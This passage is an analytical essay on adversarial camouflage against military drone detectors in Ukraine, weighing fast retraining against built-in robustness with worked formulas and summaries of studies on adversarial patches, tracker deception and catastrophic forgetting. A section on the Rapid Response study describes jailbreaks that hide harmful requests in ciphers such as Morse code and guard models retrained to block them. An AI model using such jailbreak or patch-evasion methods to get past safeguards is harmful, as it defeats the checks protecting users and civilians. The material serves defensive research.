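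Other defences, which come without a proof of robustness, look for a suspicious pattern and blank it out before the picture reaches the detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested nine of these on pictures of people, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. Average precision under attack was 31 percent without a defence. The best defence, NutNet, raised it to 77 percent and took about 71 milliseconds a picture. Another, PAD, did almost as well but took about 30 seconds a picture, in which time a Hornet would fly most of a kilometre. Removing the pattern makes sense when it is a printed sheet on a roof, but if a truck is painted all over, it would also remove most of the truck from the picture.

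### A second sensor

Combining sensors helps because a truck's crew then has to fool two kinds of sensor at once. Stripes change the light a truck reflects but do little to hide the heat of its engine. Suppose stripes make the daylight detector miss 60 percent of trucks, the thermal detector misses 30 percent, and the two fail independently. A drone that accepts a detection from either camera misses 18 percent (0.6 × 0.3). If both cameras must agree, it misses 72 percent, but it raises far fewer false alarms and is much harder to fool with a cold decoy. The best rule therefore depends on whether the army worries more about missed trucks or false targets.

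In practice, different sensors often fail together. A truck that has stood all night under a net is hard to find with either a visible-light or a thermal camera, and thick fog affects both. Engineers can train one model on images from both cameras, but it may learn to rely mostly on one, and deceiving that camera then deceives the whole system. In December 2025, Shaza Arif argued in The Forge, an Australian defence education site, that sensor channels should be independent enough that an attack on one does not disable the rest.

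A thermal camera adds cost and weight to every drone, and the model also needs labelled thermal footage. A cheaper form of the idea uses one camera. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from military AI in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND. They recommend combining image resolutions and sampling rates as well as types of sensor. A pattern that misleads the detector at one image size may fail at another, so running the model on the same frame at two sizes gives some protection without new hardware, though it needs more computing.

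### Declining to classify

A detector can also refer uncertain cases to the operator. With thresholds at 0.5 and 0.3, the drone would mark anything scoring above 0.5 as a truck, ignore anything below 0.3, and show the operator anything in between. The operator would immediately recognise the striped truck that scored 0.35 in the first section. But the drone would also show the operator sheds and haystacks that scored in the same range, and an operator watching several drones has limited time to check them.

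Withholding an attack when the software is uncertain protects better against false targets than against missed ones. It may spare a civilian van, but if a pattern lowers a truck's score to 0.1, the software does not flag the truck as a doubtful object for an operator to check. Since scores are unreliable on unfamiliar images, engineers can add a separate check, such as comparing the outputs of several models and withholding the attack if they disagree, but each extra model needs computing power. Once jamming has cut the link, the drone can no longer refer doubtful objects to an operator, so it must either attack on weak evidence or give up the target.

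### Cars seen from above

ARMOR, a method from Wang and colleagues, is the most useful test of built-in robustness here because it uses vehicles seen from above and only a few hundred training pictures. They first train a detector on ordinary pictures from the site. They then black out everything outside the labelled boxes and place random panels on the cars, which pushes the model to rely on the car instead of the road around it. This alone causes many false alarms, so in the last phase they mix the original pictures back in. None of the training pictures contains a computed pattern.

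The main test used 63 pictures from a fixed camera over a street. A computed pattern on the car roof cut the ordinary retrained detector's average confidence in the cars from 0.96 to 0.14. ARMOR's fell from 0.92 to 0.62, even though the researchers had recomputed the pattern to defeat it. Random panels in training helped little on their own, raising the ordinary detector's confidence under attack from 0.14 to 0.25. Blacking out the background raised it to 0.59.

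| Detector and setting | No pattern | Computed pattern | Pattern recomputed against this model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on a public collection, street | 56% precision | 6% precision | Yes, but the model had no defence | Woo and Lee |
| Ordinary retrained detector, street | 0.96 | 0.14 | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| ARMOR, street | 0.92 | 0.62 | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
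| ARMOR, car park filmed by drone | 0.90 | 0.71 | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| ARMOR, printed patterns on real cars | 0.92 | 0.75 | No | Wang and colleagues |
| ARMOR, printed patterns and motion blur | 0.65 | 0.59 | No | Wang and colleagues |
| ARMOR on a 5-megabyte detector | 0.68 | 0.68 | No | Wang and colleagues |

(Figures without a percent sign are average confidence in the cars.)

On motion-blurred pictures without any pattern, ARMOR averaged 0.65, while the ordinary detector averaged 0.95. ARMOR probably missed a good many cars in these pictures, a weakness that the main result does not show. This matters because drones that fly at 100 kilometres an hour take blurred pictures. The 5-megabyte detector is encouraging because a model of that size could plausibly run on a cheap module, but the researchers tested it with a pattern computed on a much larger model and did not adapt the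 pattern to the smaller one.

The ordinary detector also distinguished cars better than its score of 0.14 suggests. Its average precision under that attack was still 0.95 out of 1, which means that nearly every car scored higher than nearly everything else in the picture, but the cars fell below the usual threshold of 0.5. On that street, a much lower threshold would have recovered most of them with few false alarms. It would work less well over unfamiliar country, where sheds and haystacks also score 0.14. But an army could lower the threshold within hours of noticing a new pattern, without retraining the detector.

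### When the attacker adapts

Published robustness figures often fall once somebody designs an attack to beat the defence itself. Many defences rely on a feature that earlier attacks shared, and an attacker who knows what a defence looks for can compute a pattern that avoids it. For example, compressing a picture removes fine detail, so it helps against random pixels. Wang and colleagues found that it gave hardly any protection against computed patterns, which attackers already make smooth so that they survive printing.

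Zheng and colleagues found that attacks designed around a particular existing defence could substantially bypass it. Defences with complex or random components held up better, as did those that look for properties common to all adversarial patches. Training existing defences on a more varied set of these patches improved them by about 15 percent on average.

Even a careful test can overstate a model's robustness if the attack is weak. Wang and colleagues tried five variations of their own attack on ARMOR, and the model's average confidence ranged from 0.66 down to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) at first deceived one model on only 0.5 percent of vehicles, which made it look almost immune. They then discovered that their search for a pattern had failed, and after they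 fixed the search, the rate rose to 5.9 percent.

Comparisons between defences can be uneven when the attack is not recomputed against each one. Wang and colleagues recomputed the pattern against ARMOR, but tested three rival defences with a pattern recomputed only against the underlying detector. The rivals still averaged no more than 0.30, so a stronger attack would not have changed the ranking.

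How much of this applies to a Russian truck depends on what the Russian army knows about the drone's model. An enemy that has extracted the model from a captured drone can run the strong version of the attack. Crews who try patterns and see which trucks come back cannot run that version, so the figures for random or borrowed patterns are a better guide for them.

### Deceiving a tracker

Most strike drones in Ukraine still rely more on a tracker than on a detector, and trackers have weaknesses of their own. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied camera drones that follow a person at a constant distance. The tracker draws a box round the person in each frame, and the drone holds its distance by keeping the box the same size. If a pattern on an umbrella makes the box shrink, the software treats the person as farther away and moves the drone closer.

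In physical tests against tracking models the researchers knew, the drone came close enough for capture or a crash every time. They also produced the effect on three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without access to the software. A natural defence is to check that the box moves and changes size plausibly from frame to frame. Woo and Lee suggest similar checks for aerial detectors. FlyTrap's designers anticipated such checks and made the false box change smoothly enough to pass them.

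An attack drone is already flying at its target, so drawing it closer does not protect the target. A pattern that moved the tracker's box off the truck or made the tracker lose the truck would be more useful to a crew. Xie and colleagues point out that an operator can reselect a lost target, but an operator whose link has failed over the last 500 metres cannot. They mainly considered tracking within 20 metres, a distance that a Hornet at cruising speed covers in under a second. FlyTrap is therefore weak evidence that crews can protect trucks from attack drones, but it is good evidence that engineers should test trackers, as well as detectors, against deliberate deception.

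### Patterns outside the laboratory

Most of these results make attackers look stronger than they probably are in the field. A computed pattern depends on details that the camera has to resolve. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, a resolution that Shrestha and colleagues used, a 2-metre panel is only about 36 pixels across, and finer detail averages away. In their simulation, a printable pattern deceived one model on 69 percent of vehicles from 19 to 30 metres up, but on less than 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. The pattern also weakened as the camera moved away from directly overhead, and it never worked beyond 60 degrees.

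They printed the pattern and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. It failed in all 21 pairs of pictures taken from heights equivalent to those in the simulation. With so small a sample, the true success rate could still be as high as 13 percent, and toy cars on a driveway are not an adequate substitute for trucks. Such tests are common, however. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), a study of patterns that cover a whole vehicle, relies on a driving simulator and 1:24 scale models of an Audi.

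Tests on full-size cars are less reassuring for anyone defending a detector. Woo and Lee report tests, which they credit to a 2022 study, with printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on car roofs. Cameras 40 to 60 metres up filmed the cars in sun and shade. The detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 75 percent of its normal level, depending on the car, the light and the place. Strips laid around the car were the most effective arrangement in computer tests, but outdoors they did worse than sheets on the roof. Zheng and colleagues also found that printed patches became less effective with distance, over a range of only 9 metres.

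Dirt, rain and a flapping tarpaulin would presumably weaken a computed pattern further, since they alter the details it depends on. Zebra stripes would suffer less, because a stripe half a metre wide still covers about nine pixels at 5.6 centimetres each and still looks unusual when muddy. The blurring that defeats sophisticated patterns therefore offers little protection from the crude ones that Russian crews use.

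Zhang and colleagues concluded that many attacks designed to hide objects are operationally infeasible, because the attacker has to know too much about the model and often has to place a pattern in an impractical way. Proven techniques that don't target the algorithm, presumably including nets, smoke and driving at night, can be cheaper and more effective. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) adds that breaking into an AI system's software is often more practical than computing patterns to fool it, provided the attacker has access. The war has lowered one barrier to computing such patterns, since specialists can now recover models from unencrypted drones. Even so, engineers who spend their whole budget defending against computed patterns may be preparing for the wrong threat.

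Researchers are also trying to make patterns more practical. *VFACamou* (2026) describes camouflage clothing meant to hide soldiers from both human observers and reconnaissance drones as the drones change height and angle. The clothing reduced detection rates on several detectors. If such clothing also works in the field, it would avoid one of the main weaknesses of dazzle paint, that people notice it.

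The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started the SABER programme to find out how vulnerable fielded systems are. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on AI mostly in laboratories, with complete control over the data. SABER is forming a team to attack autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the team will have to consider several sensors at once, including a drone's colour and thermal cameras, and will receive different amounts of information about its targets. Comparing the results should show how much an enemy gains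 from capturing a model.

SABER has moved from planning to contracts. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems for attack techniques and assessment tools. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes teams already developing such tools. SABER is meant to measure vulnerability, so even if it succeeds, someone else would still have to build the more robust model.

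### Larger general-purpose models

Small onboard detectors learn from a narrow set of pictures. A large general-purpose vision model's training data includes zebras, painted buses and probably dazzle ships, so a striped truck should be less unlike what it was trained on. Operators can also instruct it in words, such as "find any truck, whatever its colour". These are good reasons to expect it to perform better than a small detector against crude paint.

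Training a model broadly does not guarantee that it will resist computed patterns. Shrestha and colleagues tested CLIPSeg, a model that outlines whatever object a user describes, with patterns they had computed on two other models. When they asked it for "a car", patterns restricted to printable colours deceived it on 43 percent of vehicles. The same patterns deceived SegFormer-B0, a narrower model on which they had been computed, on only 15 percent, and SegFormer-B2, a related model, on less than 2 percent. These rates include any errors caused simply by covering part of the vehicle. CLIPSeg is also small by current standards, so newer models may do much better, and zebra stripes are a different problem from a computed decal.

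General-purpose models are too large for a cheap drone. The small detector that Wang and colleagues tested has 3 million parameters and takes up 5 megabytes. A general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, which is modest today, takes up 7 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, about 1,400 times as much. A $50 module cannot hold a model that size, let alone run it on several frames a second. An expensive reconnaissance drone might carry a smaller version.

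A model too large for a strike drone's chip can still help on the ground. It could check reconnaissance video for trucks that the small detectors missed, which would help engineers find a new disguise sooner. Before any new disguise appears, engineers could also use the large model to label images for training the drone's small detector, passing on some of its broader recognition ability.

### The first encounter

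Software updates come too late for the first drones that encounter a new disguise, which matters most if the enemy has saved the disguise for the start of an offensive. The defenders have a serious problem if their detector still finds half the trucks, but they may lose the battle if it finds almost none.

If a detector still finds some of the trucks despite their new paint, the drone can send back pictures of them with boxes already drawn. Engineers can start work on those pictures the same day, so some built-in robustness may also shorten the update lag.

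Nobody can measure robustness against a disguise that does not exist yet. The nearest substitute is to test the model on whole families of disguise kept out of training, for example by training it on stripes and nets and testing it on swirls and cardboard. If it does well on the unseen families, that is some reason to trust it on its first day in the field, although the enemy may still invent a disguise unlike any of them.

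## A worked comparison of fast updating and built-in robustness

A robust detector gives some protection from the first day of a new disguise, while an update gives better protection but comes later. The examples below use illustrative rates and times to compare how many trucks each approach finds over a long campaign.

### Average detection over one cycle

Imagine that every Russian truck appears in new paint on the same day, and that T days later they all change it again. For the first L days, Ukraine's drones carry a detector that has never trained on the paint, and it finds a share *u* of the passing trucks. Then every drone gets the update, and the detector finds a larger share *m* for the rest of the cycle. Its average over the cycle is

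*m* − (*m* − *u*) × min(L ÷ T, 1).

The "min" stops the ratio at 1, because drones whose updates always come too late never do better than *u*.

Now compare this with a robust detector that nobody ever updates and that finds a steady share *r* of the trucks whatever their paint. Updating does better when

L ÷ T < (*m* − *r*) ÷ (*m* − *u*).

Suppose *m* is 0.85, *u* is 0.35 and *r* is 0.65. The right-hand side is then 0.20 ÷ 0.50, or 0.4, so the update has to arrive before 40 percent of the cycle has passed. If the paint changes every 42 days, the break-even lag is 16.8 days. An army that needs 10 days to update averages 0.73, which beats the robust detector. One that needs 30 days averages 0.49, well below the 0.65 it would get from the robust detector with no updates.

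If the paint changes every 14 days instead, the army with the 10-day lag also averages 0.49, because 10 ÷ 14 is the same ratio as 30 ÷ 42. That army still has an update for every disguise before the enemy drops it, so updating faster than the enemy repaints is not enough to beat built-in robustness. With these numbers, the army has to update two and a half times as fast as the enemy repaints.

The comparison is fair only if both detectors raise the same number of false alarms. Otherwise engineers could increase *r* just by lowering the confidence threshold.

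### Updating a robust detector

An army can also update a robust detector. Suppose it finds 0.65 of the trucks before retraining on their paint and 0.80 after. The 0.80 is a little below the ordinary detector's 0.85, because robustness usually reduces accuracy somewhat. With a 10-day lag, the updated robust detector averages 0.76 when the paint changes every 42 days and 0.69 when it changes every 14.

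| Detector | Update lag | Paint changes every 42 days | Paint changes every 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, updated | 10 days | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary, updated | 30 days | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Robust, never updated | None | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Robust, updated | 10 days | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Robust, updated | 30 days | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The combination does well because the robust detector loses only 15 percentage points to new paint, compared with 50 for the ordinary detector. In a 42-day cycle, each extra day of lag lowers the ordinary detector's average by 1.2 points and the robust one's by less than 0.4. The ordinary detector does better only if its updates arrive within the first seventh of the cycle, which is 6 days out of 42 or 2 days out of 14.

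This also means an army with a robust detector gains less from speeding up its loop. Cutting the lag from 10 days to 5 in a 42-day cycle adds about 6 points to the ordinary detector's average but less than 2 to the robust one's. An army with limited money should probably not pay for both the fastest possible loop and the most robust detector.

Robustness may also lengthen the cycle. A crew that can cut detection by only 15 points, rather than 50, may not bother to repaint, or may need longer to find a pattern that works. If the cycle lengthens from 14 days to 21, the updated robust detector's average rises from 0.69 to 0.73.

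These averages matter less if the enemy saves a disguise for the start of an offensive, before any update can arrive.

### How much testing is worth the wait

In practice, some updates make the detector worse, though the comparison so far has assumed that every update works. Engineers can catch more of these bad updates by testing for longer, but the drones keep flying with the old detector during the tests.

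Let τ be the extra days of testing. Each of them costs *m* − *u* in detection. In return, the chance of sending out a bad update falls from *q* to *q*′. A bad update finds only a share *b* of the trucks, and it takes D days before someone notices and replaces it with a working one. The extra tests pay if

(*q* − *q*′) × D × (*m* − *b*) > τ × (*m* − *u*).

If testing cuts the chance of a bad update from 0.20 to 0.05, a bad update lasts 7 days, and *b* is 0.25, the left side is 0.63 and the limit for the ordinary detector is about 1.3 days. One extra day of testing is therefore worthwhile, but three are not. The limit is lower when the paint changes every 14 days. After a 10-day lag, the new detector is used for only four days before the next change, so a bad one does less harm and even a full day of testing is too long.

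With the robust detector, each day of delay does less harm, so the same tests are worth running even if they delay the update by up to about 3.9 days. Robustness therefore gives engineers time to check their work, which is another reason to combine it with updates.

The calculation so far counts only missed trucks. A bad update can also make the detector report trucks that aren't there, and a drone may then hit a civilian van. Let *h* be the number of extra wrongful strikes a bad update causes for each truck that passes, and *k* the number of missed trucks the army considers as bad as one wrongful strike. In the formula, *m* − *b* becomes *m* − *b* + *k* × *h*. If a bad update causes one extra wrongful strike for every 100 trucks that pass, and the army considers that strike as bad as 100 missed trucks, the limit for the ordinary detector rises from 1.3 days to 3.4. If the army considers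 it as bad as 1,000 missed trucks, the limit is about 22 days.

Twenty-two days of tests would push the lag well past the 16.8-day break-even point. An army that gives civilians this much weight and needs such long tests should use a robust detector and update it rarely, or keep a person in the decision. If an operator catches nine out of ten false targets, the limit goes back to 3.4 days. The value of *k* changes the answer more than any technical number does, and people disagree about it for moral reasons that measuring detectors will not settle.

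### What happened with security patches

People who run computer networks face a similar choice between installing a security patch at once, when it may be faulty, and waiting while attackers exploit the hole. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, worked out a rule for it. If installing a patch costs almost nothing in itself, an administrator should install it on the first day *t* when

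p_fail(*t*) ≤ C × p_breach(*t*).

Here p_fail is the chance that the patch is faulty, p_breach is the chance of a break-in without it, and C is the cost of recovering from a break-in divided by the cost of recovering from a bad patch. Over time, p_fail falls as other users install the patch and report problems, while p_breach rises as attack tools spread.

Beattie and colleagues then looked up 136 publicly listed vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches to assess. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18 percent. Adam Shostack, one of the researchers, wrote on a security mailing list that the rate was about one in six and that most replacements came within about 30 days. He also remarked that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that worked, which is a good reason to count patches rather than rely on memory.

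The 18 percent is close to the 0.20 assumed above for *q*, but that is a coincidence. Patches and retrained detectors fail in different ways, and a vendor may revise a patch for a minor fault. The time it took to discover the faults is more informative. The median time from a patch's release to the announcement of a fault was 17.5 days, and the longest was 500 days. If a bad detector also lasted 17.5 days instead of 7, the limit for extra testing would rise from 1.3 days to about 3.2. A bad detector might well last longer, since a missed truck is harder to notice than a crashed server.

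Beattie and colleagues suggested installing patches 10 or 30 days after release, because the curve of resolved problems flattened at those points. They meant this for administrators without the resources to test every patch immediately, and warned that the flattening might be an artifact of their small sample.

Drone units should not copy the advice to wait. Waiting works for an administrator because thousands of other people install the patch first and find its faults, and Beattie and colleagues noted that it would work much less well if everyone waited. No other army is trying out Ukraine's truck detector, so Ukraine would have to do its own early testing through a staged release, sending the update to a small part of the fleet first. A ten-day wait also uses up little of a security patch's useful life, because the patch keeps its hole closed indefinitely, whereas a detector retrained on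 this month's paint may be useful for only a few weeks.

### Half-painted convoys and half-updated fleets

In practice, trucks change their paint at different times. If 30 percent of them wear the new pattern, an old detector does badly only on those. The robust detector then loses much of its advantage, because most trucks are still familiar, and it finds fewer of those (0.80 against 0.85). The break-even lag in a 42-day cycle rises from 16.8 days to nearly 27, so a slow update loop may be good enough against scattered experiments with zebra stripes.

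Updating only part of the drone fleet has the opposite effect. With a 10-day lag and a 42-day cycle, the ordinary detector averages 0.73 if every drone gets the update. If only half of them do, the average is 0.54, well below the robust detector. About 79 percent of the fleet needs the update for the ordinary detector to match the robust one. A unit that relies on new deliveries instead of updating its existing drones is unlikely to reach that share in time.

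The most doubtful assumption is that the enemy changes paint on a fixed schedule and sends the same number of trucks every day. He could instead send half of the cycle's trucks in the first ten days, before the update arrives, and the ordinary detector would then find 0.60 of them instead of 0.73. He could also wait until losses rise, conclude that an update has arrived, and repaint, which would make T depend on L. If crews need four days after each update to notice it and repaint, a 10-day lag produces a 14-day cycle and an average detection rate of 0.49. Halving the lag to 5 days shortens the cycle to 9 days, so the average rises only to 0.57. Ukraine would need a lag under 2.7 days to beat the robust detector.

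Enemy crews are probably not this alert at the moment, because they have little idea which trucks the detector missed and why. If they needed a month to notice an update, the cycle would be about as long as in the first example. So Ukraine gains something from hiding when it updates its detectors and what they can recognise, apart from how fast it updates them.

### Retraining against an enemy who responds

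Once both sides respond to each other, the contest becomes a game in the mathematical sense, where each side's best choice depends on the other's. Suppose crews can choose stripes or swirls, and Ukraine has one detector trained on each pattern. The matching detector finds 85% of the trucks, and the other finds 35%.

| | Crews paint stripes | Crews paint swirls |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on stripes | 0.85 | 0.35 |
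| Detector trained on swirls | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| Robust detector | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Without the robust detector, one side can always gain by switching. The crews want the paint that Ukraine's detector doesn't match, and Ukraine wants the detector that matches the crews' paint. The best either side can do is choose between its two options at random, with equal odds, so that the other cannot exploit a habit. Detection then averages 0.60. The robust detector achieves 0.65 against either paint, and the crews cannot lower that by switching between these two patterns.

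The table also suggests an easier improvement, which is for Ukraine to train one detector on both patterns. That detector may find nearly 85% of the trucks in either pattern, and the crews would then need a third pattern to gain anything. Engineers lose this advantage if they drop last month's pattern from the training set to make room for this month's.

A branch of machine-learning theory called performative prediction studies whether this kind of exchange ever ends. It covers any model that, once in use, changes the data it will meet later. *Performative Prediction* (2020) analyses the obvious strategy of retraining after every change. Write θₜ for the parameters of the model in use and D(θₜ) for the data that result from using it. The next model is

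θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average error on data drawn from D(θₜ).

The process settles if it reaches a stable point, where the model is already the best one for the data its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it. For detectors, that would mean crews have stopped changing their paint in response to the detector, or change it in ways that don't require another update.

The main theorem gives a condition under which retraining is certain to reach a single stable point:

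ε < γ ÷ β.

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. A large γ means that the error rises steeply as the parameters move away from their best values, which keeps those values from moving far when the data shift. A large β means that a shift in the data can strongly alter the direction in which training moves the parameters. A change of one unit in the parameters can therefore move the next round's best parameters by at most ε × β ÷ γ. If that product is 0.5, each round of retraining changes the model at most half as much as the round before, so the changes shrink toward zero. A later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), calls this convergence at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining distance to the stable point shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

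If the data respond too strongly to the model, retraining can fail to settle. The 2020 paper includes a toy case in which the model is a single number and retraining makes it alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although the best choice is to stay at one half. If an enemy always moves to the opposite extreme, and the error is the squared distance between the model's number and his, a model that keeps jumping to his last position has an error of 1 every time. A model that stays at one half is a compromise, like a robust detector. It is never exactly right, but its error is always 0.25.

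The theorem offers little reassurance about real detectors because it requires strong convexity, roughly an error surface shaped like a single steep bowl. A neural network's error, as a function of its parameters, doesn't have that shape. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) describes the data as responding to the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits the war better, since crews respond to which trucks get hit. But an enemy looking for whatever the detector handles worst may jump from stripes to swirls after a small change in the detector's predictions, which would violate the sensitivity condition. Without a guarantee, the exchange may or may not settle down.

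Both sides might also stop changing because the side using the detector has lost, for instance if the trucks now travel under nets that no detector works through.

Keeping older data seems to help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) studies retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. It proves that this method reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, and finds that it converges faster on several benchmarks. The paper doesn't study camouflage, but its results are consistent with the lesson from the game above that engineers should keep the old disguises in the training set.

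### Does the faster side win?

Clark and colleagues' claim that the faster adapter wins covers much more than detectors. They write in their executive summary that some features of the Ukrainian battlefield, such as flight profiles and communication networks, change over weeks instead of years. The summary does not give a lag, a countermeasure interval or the performance gain from each change, which are the numbers needed to choose between updating and robustness for a detector.

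Clark's own account of the war suggests a limit to the advantage. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, an April 2026 episode of the podcast From the Crow's Nest, he credits Ukraine's early success to faster adaptation, but says the war is now a stalemate partly because the Russians have started to adapt and can keep up. The first table shows how that could happen with detectors. If an army keeps its lag at 10 days but the enemy learns to change paint every 14 days instead of every 42, the army's average falls from 0.73 to 0.49.

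Clark says that such a competition has no final answer, because the opponent always develops another countermeasure. This is a fair argument against relying on a single robust detector forever, but not against making each version robust.

Clark's argument about testing is close to the arithmetic above. He argues that the whole process has to speed up, from collecting intelligence to fielding the result, because new ideas otherwise go unused until someone can test them. If testing takes 6 days of a 10-day lag, halving the time for everything else saves only 2 days. Clark wants to move more testing into simulation and to fit deployed units with instruments so that their missions also serve as tests. If simulated tests catch as many bad updates in a day as a test range catches in a week, the choice between speed and safety becomes much easier. Whether simulation can do this for detectors depends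 on how closely simulated trucks resemble real ones.

### An experiment with language models

A controlled experiment has compared a defence before and after a rapid update, but it concerns chatbots. Large language models refuse many harmful requests, and people try to get round the refusals with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block them quickly, since nobody has built a model that resists them all. It notes that people have publicly broken even leading defences within hours of release.

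The researchers used six jailbreak strategies against three language models. Each model had a guard, a second model that reads incoming prompts and blocks suspicious ones. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to imitate the example, and the researchers retrained the guard on these imitations together with harmless requests. They tested the guard on new prompts that used the same strategies, and on variants it had not seen. In one strategy, the attacker writes the harmful request in a simple cipher. The guard trained on examples in a letter-shifting cipher or in numerical character codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code.

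The best method cut the success rate of the familiar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and that of the unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. The guard blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before, though Peng and colleagues caution that this small increase may partly reflect training on harmless requests from the same collection as the test. Without the imitations, attacks still succeeded 12 percent of the time on average across familiar and unseen attacks, compared with about 1.3 percent with the full set.

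This is the best evidence here that retraining on very few examples can work. It also bears on a weakness in the formulas, which assume that each new disguise fools the detector as badly as the last. Peng and colleagues found that an update against one attack also protected against its variants. If retraining on stripes helped against swirls in the same way, *u* would rise over time. With *u* at 0.50 instead of 0.35, the ordinary detector with a 10-day lag and a 14-day cycle would average 0.60 instead of 0.49, which is still slightly below the robust detector.

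The result may not carry over to drones. When a language model imitates a jailbreak, it produces text, which is what a real attacker would send, but computer-made stripes may not look like real ones. Peng and colleagues also assumed that someone can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards by reviewing the model's answers, but missed trucks leave nothing similar to review. A company also only has to update its own servers, rather than drones in the field. The experiment measured how many examples the defence needed, not how many days, so it gives no value for L.

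The attackers in the experiment were also less dangerous than a real enemy. The researchers chose the unseen variants themselves, and nobody searched for prompts that would beat the retrained guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works might design attacks to evade it.

They also say that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm, because defenders then have time to fix the problem before much damage builds up. They think it may be inadequate on its own where a single failure can do great harm. Missing a truck usually does little harm, but hitting a bus full of civilians does great harm that a later update to the detector can't undo.

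## Barely tested updates and how to test them quickly

A hurried update can itself cause a drone to attack a bus. Retraining can change any of a detector's outputs, including those for vehicles that nobody considered when collecting the new pictures. The new model may start flagging vehicles it should ignore, or miss targets that the old one found.

### Military buses and school buses

De Cubber told RFE/RL that the list of things such software may target has to stay tightly constrained, so that a detector trained on military buses does not pick out school buses. An update to counter new paint tends to widen that list, because a detector that learns to rely less on a military bus's colour relies more on its shape, which a school bus shares.

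Average scores can make an update's extra false alarms look harmless. Suppose 20 striped military trucks and 200 civilian trucks use a road in a day. The old detector flags 7 of the military trucks and 2 of the civilian ones, and the updated detector flags 17 and 10. Civilian trucks now make up 37 percent of the flagged vehicles, up from 22 percent, even though detection rose from 35 percent to 85 and false alarms rose only from 1 percent to 5. A test on equal numbers of military and civilian trucks would hide this problem, because civilian trucks would make up only 6 percent of the vehicles the updated detector flagged.

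An operator who looks carefully at each vehicle would catch most of these mistakes, but after the update he has 27 flagged vehicles to check instead of 9. Schwennesen and colleagues watched Ukrainian crews at work and saw that fast targeting leaves little room for hesitation. They warn that the operator's role can shrink to confirming whatever the software proposes.

### What a retrained model forgets

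A detector uses the same parameters for every kind of target, so retraining it on pictures that include no older targets can make it worse at recognising them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a drone detector on three public collections of thermal video in turn and measured how much it forgot. The first collection showed mostly drones of ordinary size, and the last showed almost only tiny ones. Before training on the last collection, the detector's mean average precision on the first was 0.64. That precision had fallen to 0.07 by the time the detector did best on the tiny drones, and it ended at 0.02. The detector lost almost all its ability to find large drones during the first pass through the last collection. It gained very little from that training,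 since its precision on the tiny drones never exceeded 0.08.

Switching from ordinary to tiny drones is a much bigger change than repainting a truck, so a truck detector would probably lose much less. But the experiment also showed that engineers can't judge the loss by how much the model has changed and have to test it on the old targets. The trained parameters changed less in the last round than in the one before, when the detector had lost only 0.03.

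Mixing some old pictures into the training roughly halved the total loss, from 0.61 to 0.31. Nguyen and colleagues kept 300 pictures from the first collection, 75 from each of four size classes, and showed the model one of them for every four new ones. Picking the 300 at random within each size class lowered the loss further, to 0.22. The researchers ran each version only once and call the results preliminary, so the ranking of the two methods may not hold. Still, keeping a few hundred pictures of every old target and disguise requires almost no resources.

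Training on everything together avoids much of the problem, though it takes longer. *YOLO-IOD* (2025) compares detectors that learned new object types in several steps with detectors that learned all types at once. In one setting, the detectors trained in steps scored 7 to 30 percent lower, depending on the method.

A model can also improve on average while getting worse on particular pictures. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on some categories and then replaced them with models that covered more. In one comparison on ImageNet, the error rate on the old categories fell from 25.6 percent to 22.3 percent. But 6.1 percent of the pictures went from right to wrong, while about 9.4 percent went from wrong to right. An engineer who saw only the averages would report a gain of about 3 points and miss the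 new errors.

In Ricci and colleagues' main comparison, 9 percent of the ImageNet pictures regressed, as did 14 percent of those in CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs. They then made the new model imitate the old one where the old one had been right, and adjusted the training to favour the old categories. This reduced the regressions to about 6 and 9 percent, still well over half of the original number.

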